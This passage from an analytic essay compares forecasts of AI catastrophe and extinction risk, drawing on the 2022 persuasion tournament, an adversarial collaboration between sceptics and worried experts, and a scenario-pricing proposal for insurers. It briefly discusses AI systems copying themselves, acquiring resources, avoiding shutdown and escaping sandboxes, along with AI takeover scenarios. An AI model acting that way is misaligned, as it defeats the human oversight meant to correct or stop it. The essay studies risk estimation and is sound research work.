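In the project's view, merging the two kinds of argument in any deep way seemed close to impossible. The model is good at making people state their weights, which are otherwise hidden in the final number.

### What the tournament's forecasters said

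The largest set of estimates with written reasons comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, where they tried to persuade one another. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the median estimates for AI. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

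| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction is about 8 times the superforecasters' by 2100 but 200 times by 2030, so in relative terms the two groups disagreed most about the near future.

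The teams' written summaries show a mixture of the two methods, rather than superforecasters using base rates and experts using scenarios. Some forecasters argued from history. One team thought that killing so many people was very unlikely on any reading of the base rate, and others pointed out that earlier predictions of human-level AI had failed. But much of the case for low numbers also consisted of scenarios. To cause extinction under the tournament's definition, an AI system would have to kill nearly all of the two million people one team counted in the Sahara, and the roughly 10,000 members of uncontacted tribes. Several teams saw no reason for it to do this, since those people would be no threat to it, and one team compared them to raccoons, which people have no reason to wipe out.

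Forecasters with higher estimates answered that an AI system could kill people without hunting them down, for example by removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from rusting, or by cooling the planet to suit its computers. They also listed engineered pathogens, nuclear war and attacks on supply chains, and noted that a single careless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe. They used historical evidence too, pointing out that recent AI progress had been faster than most predictions.

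The remote-population argument partly explains why superforecasters thought a catastrophe by 2100 more than five times as likely as extinction. The argument gives much less reason to think a permanent loss of control is unlikely, since that could happen even if every remote population survived.

After the tournament, many participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. The median rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among AI experts. The later question covered extinction from any cause, so the increase isn't all due to AI, but it shows how much of the superforecasters' optimism depended on slow progress. AGI by 2070 looks far more likely now than it did in 2022, so someone who trusts the superforecasters' judgement about everything else should use a figure much closer to 1% than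 to 0.225%.

### How much the forecasters disagreed

The individual forecasts behind the tournament's medians vary widely. Among the published estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100 from 88 superforecasters, the highest is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. Fifteen specialists in existential risk agreed more closely, but their answers still differed by a factor of ten or more.

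With a range like that, a few tiny answers could pull a geometric mean far down. The tournament's organisers mostly reported medians, which avoid this problem but don't reflect how high the highest estimates are.

Some of the spread may come from how people express small numbers. In a related survey, members of the public gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When they answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* asked whether the same effect might explain the experts' high figures. An employee of the institute replied that the effect had surprised everyone there, but that experts had mostly thought their views through already and superforecasters were used to probabilities. That sounds right, though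 an effect a tenth as large on a logarithmic scale would still change an estimate by a factor of four.

General outlook seems to affect the estimates too. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Knowledge of neural networks can't explain that, so the estimates probably differ partly because people disagree about how fragile civilisation is.

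The organisers also tried to identify the better long-range forecasters without waiting until 2100. They asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and rewarded those who came closest. The best fifth of the superforecasters at this task gave a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100. The best fifth of the AI experts, a group of only five people, gave 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all the AI experts.

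The superforecasters' higher scores are weak evidence for the lower figures. Both groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well, and superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. They are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years, and predicting each other's answers is a different skill from predicting what AI will do.

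### Whether the causes add up to the total

The tournament asked about the total risk separately from the individual causes, so we can compare the two sets of answers. Ord also estimated both, but his estimates are for existential catastrophe.

| Cause | Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Ord, existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
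| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and similar | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| Climate and other environmental damage | – | – | 0.2% |
| Other and unforeseen human causes | – | – | 5.3% |
| Sum of the causes | 7.98% | 0.47% | 19.0% |
| Stated total | 9.05% | 1% | 16.7% |

The probabilities Ord gives for individual causes add up to slightly more than his total. Treating the causes as independent, which avoids double-counting futures with two catastrophes, lowers the combined probability to 17.8%, and rounding can easily account for the remaining difference. Over a quarter of the sum comes from human causes that are minor or unforeseen. Few published estimates assign so much probability to this residual category, and the experiments with car fault trees suggest that most people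 assign it too little.

The superforecasters' probabilities for the listed causes add up to slightly less than their total for catastrophe and less than half their total for extinction. Support theory predicts the opposite, that the probabilities of parts judged separately will add up to more than the probability of the whole.

They may have been thinking of unlisted causes. But the gap could also arise even if no forecaster believed in one, because the medians for individual causes need not add up to the median total. If three forecasters each put 3% on a different cause and zero on the other two, each has a total of 3%, but the median for every cause is zero. 1% is also a natural answer for someone who thinks extinction very unlikely and is working in percentages. In addition, forecasters answered the questions about pathogens in a later survey, to avoid spreading dangerous information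 during the tournament.

We can't run the same check on the experts because their medians come from different groups. The medians for all causes together, 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, come from specialists in several fields, while the 3% for AI comes from the AI specialists alone.

Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree about the relative size of the risks, though not about their absolute size. They do rank the risks in the same order, with AI first, nuclear war next and natural causes last, but their ratios are quite different. Ord thinks AI is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters think it is about five times as likely to cause extinction. Some of this difference comes from the definitions, because Ord's includes an AI takeover with survivors and the tournament's does not.

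### Why sceptics and worried experts disagree

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument, despite prizes for persuasion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 follow-up study, 11 sceptics (nine of them superforecasters) and 11 worried experts spent eight weeks reading, talking and looking for the source of their disagreement.

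The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The fall was only partly due to the sceptics. Of six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to policymakers and the public having begun to pay attention to AI after GPT-4 came out.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found that the sceptics and the worried group could each summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding didn't explain their disagreement. Both groups also expected powerful AI to arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would beat people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the worried group gave 88%.

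The worried group and the sceptics disagreed about what would happen next and how fast. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Those outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and a collapse in human wellbeing. The groups were much closer on whether AI would eventually do serious harm than on whether it would end civilisation this century.

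Both sides used base rates but disagreed about which to start from. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the disappearance of large mammals when humans arrived. The worried group also put more trust in arguments with several logical steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

Readers of *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed about how to interpret that last difference. One suggested that it came from the arguments each side has to make, not from temperament. Nothing like an AI takeover has ever happened, so a sceptic can point to history, while a worried person has to explain in several steps why the future will be different. Another reader accepted this but thought it didn't help the worried group, because long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, whatever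 the reason for making them. This reader also thought it was a bad sign for an argument if it failed to persuade people with excellent forecasting records.

The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is also hard to defend. A sceptic who is unsure which group is right, and gives the worried group's 20% a weight of just 10% and 0.12% the rest, gets 2.1%. To stay at 0.12%, a sceptic can give the 20% view a weight of at most 0.6%, even if the risk is otherwise zero. Moving from 0.12% to 20% requires evidence about 200 times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. But a sceptic could have good reasons to reject the worried group's argument and still be less than 99.4% sure that it is wrong.

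The worried group has a similar problem. If its members had given the sceptics' view a 50% weight, they could have reached an overall estimate of 20% only by putting the risk near 40% assuming their own view was right.

Many of the sceptics didn't find their own estimates reassuring. One called a 1% risk high, and another saw no reason for policy to treat a 1% chance of mass death differently from a 25% chance. When superforecasters and experts in the tournament divided an extra $10,000 among ways of reducing existential risk, both groups gave AI the largest share.

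The study also looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and would resolve the disagreement, but found none that would reduce it much. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator, such as METR, would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would reduce the gap between the estimates of a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5.

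To show how informative the better questions were for one person, Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some piece of good news at 20%. If the good news comes, the participant's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is still 25%, as it has to be for anyone whose beliefs are consistent.

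The sceptics said they would respond more to demonstrations of dangerous abilities than to theory. The sandbox escapes that AI companies have since admitted are therefore more relevant to them than further theoretical arguments, although escaping a sandbox falls well short of demonstrating all the abilities in the METR question.

### Newer surveys

Surveys since then have mostly let respondents choose their method. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for example, asked AI researchers for a probability without telling them to begin with a base rate or to work through steps. An answer of 5% might come from a calculation, a memory of someone else's number or a general feeling, and the median mixes all of these in unknown proportions. The answers from Kauk's language models often referred to surveys and experts, so treating those answers as further evidence would make the problem worse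 by counting the same opinions twice.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel was slightly more structured. Its experts gave separate estimates for rapid and slow AI progress, which made one step of their reasoning explicit.

The 2026 panel put the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 at 5%, assuming rapid progress. The tournament's AI experts had given the same figure in 2022 without that assumption, so the panel was, if anything, slightly less worried, even though AI had improved faster than almost anyone expected in the four years between. The two groups were different people, chosen in different ways, so we can't tell whether anyone changed their mind. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that faster progress has steadily raised expert estimates.

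The three rounds of answers in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* let the 272 experts correct mistakes, but also made their final answers far from independent. If a persuasive scenario circulated in the first round, it may have influenced hundreds of answers in the third.

### Writing the scenarios and pricing them separately

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the work between two teams. One team writes detailed stories of AI catastrophes. The other, made up of insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risk, estimates how often each kind of event would happen and how much damage it would do.

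The idea comes from terrorism insurance in the United States. The government sends insurers a detailed description of a hypothetical attack and asks how much it would cost them. In one description, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning, with the wind blowing north-east at 5 to 10 miles per hour.

Carpenter and colleagues describe a similar scenario for AI. A terrorist asks an AI system for a nerve agent that is cheap to make from common ingredients, gets into a laboratory, and leaves traces of the poison in 20 New York subway cars during the morning rush. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the subway shuts down. Because the scenario has definite steps, readers can also see where someone might have stopped the attack, for instance by monitoring requests for toxic molecules.

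They sort possible catastrophes into events that people have observed, events that people have imagined, and events known only to God. Each new story moves an event from the last group to the imagined ones. The estimate of expected damage per year then has two parts:

expected damage = (observed events per year × average damage) + (imagined events per year × average damage)

An analyst who uses only observed events has just the first part. Carpenter and colleagues allow for the fact that such a person may think informally about other possibilities, and so pick up a fraction π of the second part. The shortfall is

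(1 − π) × imagined events per year × average damage

Suppose two AI incidents a year each cost $1 billion, and underwriters think an imagined attack that would cost $500 billion has a 1% chance of happening each year (all figures are invented). The expected annual loss is $2 billion from the observed incidents plus $5 billion from the imagined attack, or $7 billion in total. An analyst who accounts for only a fifth of the risk from the imagined attack would estimate $3 billion, less than half the total.

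The history-only estimate also makes yearly damage look far too predictable. If every event of a given type costs the same amount, the standard deviation of yearly damage is about $1.4 billion from the observed incidents alone and about $50 billion with the imagined attack included. An insurer that relied on the first figure could go bankrupt in one bad year.

Much of this apparent proof that speculation improves estimates comes from the assumptions. In the basic model, the underwriters' mistakes about damage average out to zero, so adding imagined events can only fill in what is missing. If the underwriters put the chance of the attack at 5% a year instead of 1%, the total would be $27 billion, almost four times too high. The analyst who ignored the imagined attack would then be closer to the true figure.

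Carpenter and colleagues consider that possibility, and it is their main reason for separating the writers from the underwriters. Writers have a strong incentive to make a story gripping, while underwriters with no stake in it can judge the event terrible but almost certain not to happen. This separation should help because writers tend to believe their own stories. But the underwriters still have to read the stories, and the professional forecasters in Istanbul overestimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland in a scenario that somebody else had written.

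In the terrorism exercise, insurers mainly estimate how much an attack would cost, which they can calculate from the buildings they insure and the wages of people who work nearby. They get little practice at the harder task of estimating how likely the attack is. The exact scenario, a bomb on that corner at that minute, has almost no chance of happening, so underwriters would have to price a whole class of similar attacks. Two scenarios might then represent overlapping classes, and adding their probabilities would count some attacks twice.

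The method also leaves out harm that builds up gradually, and neither team can estimate the probability of an event that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that participants may become overconfident and forget how much is still missing. They don't give a figure for AI, and suggest that trying the method is the best way to find out whether it is useful.
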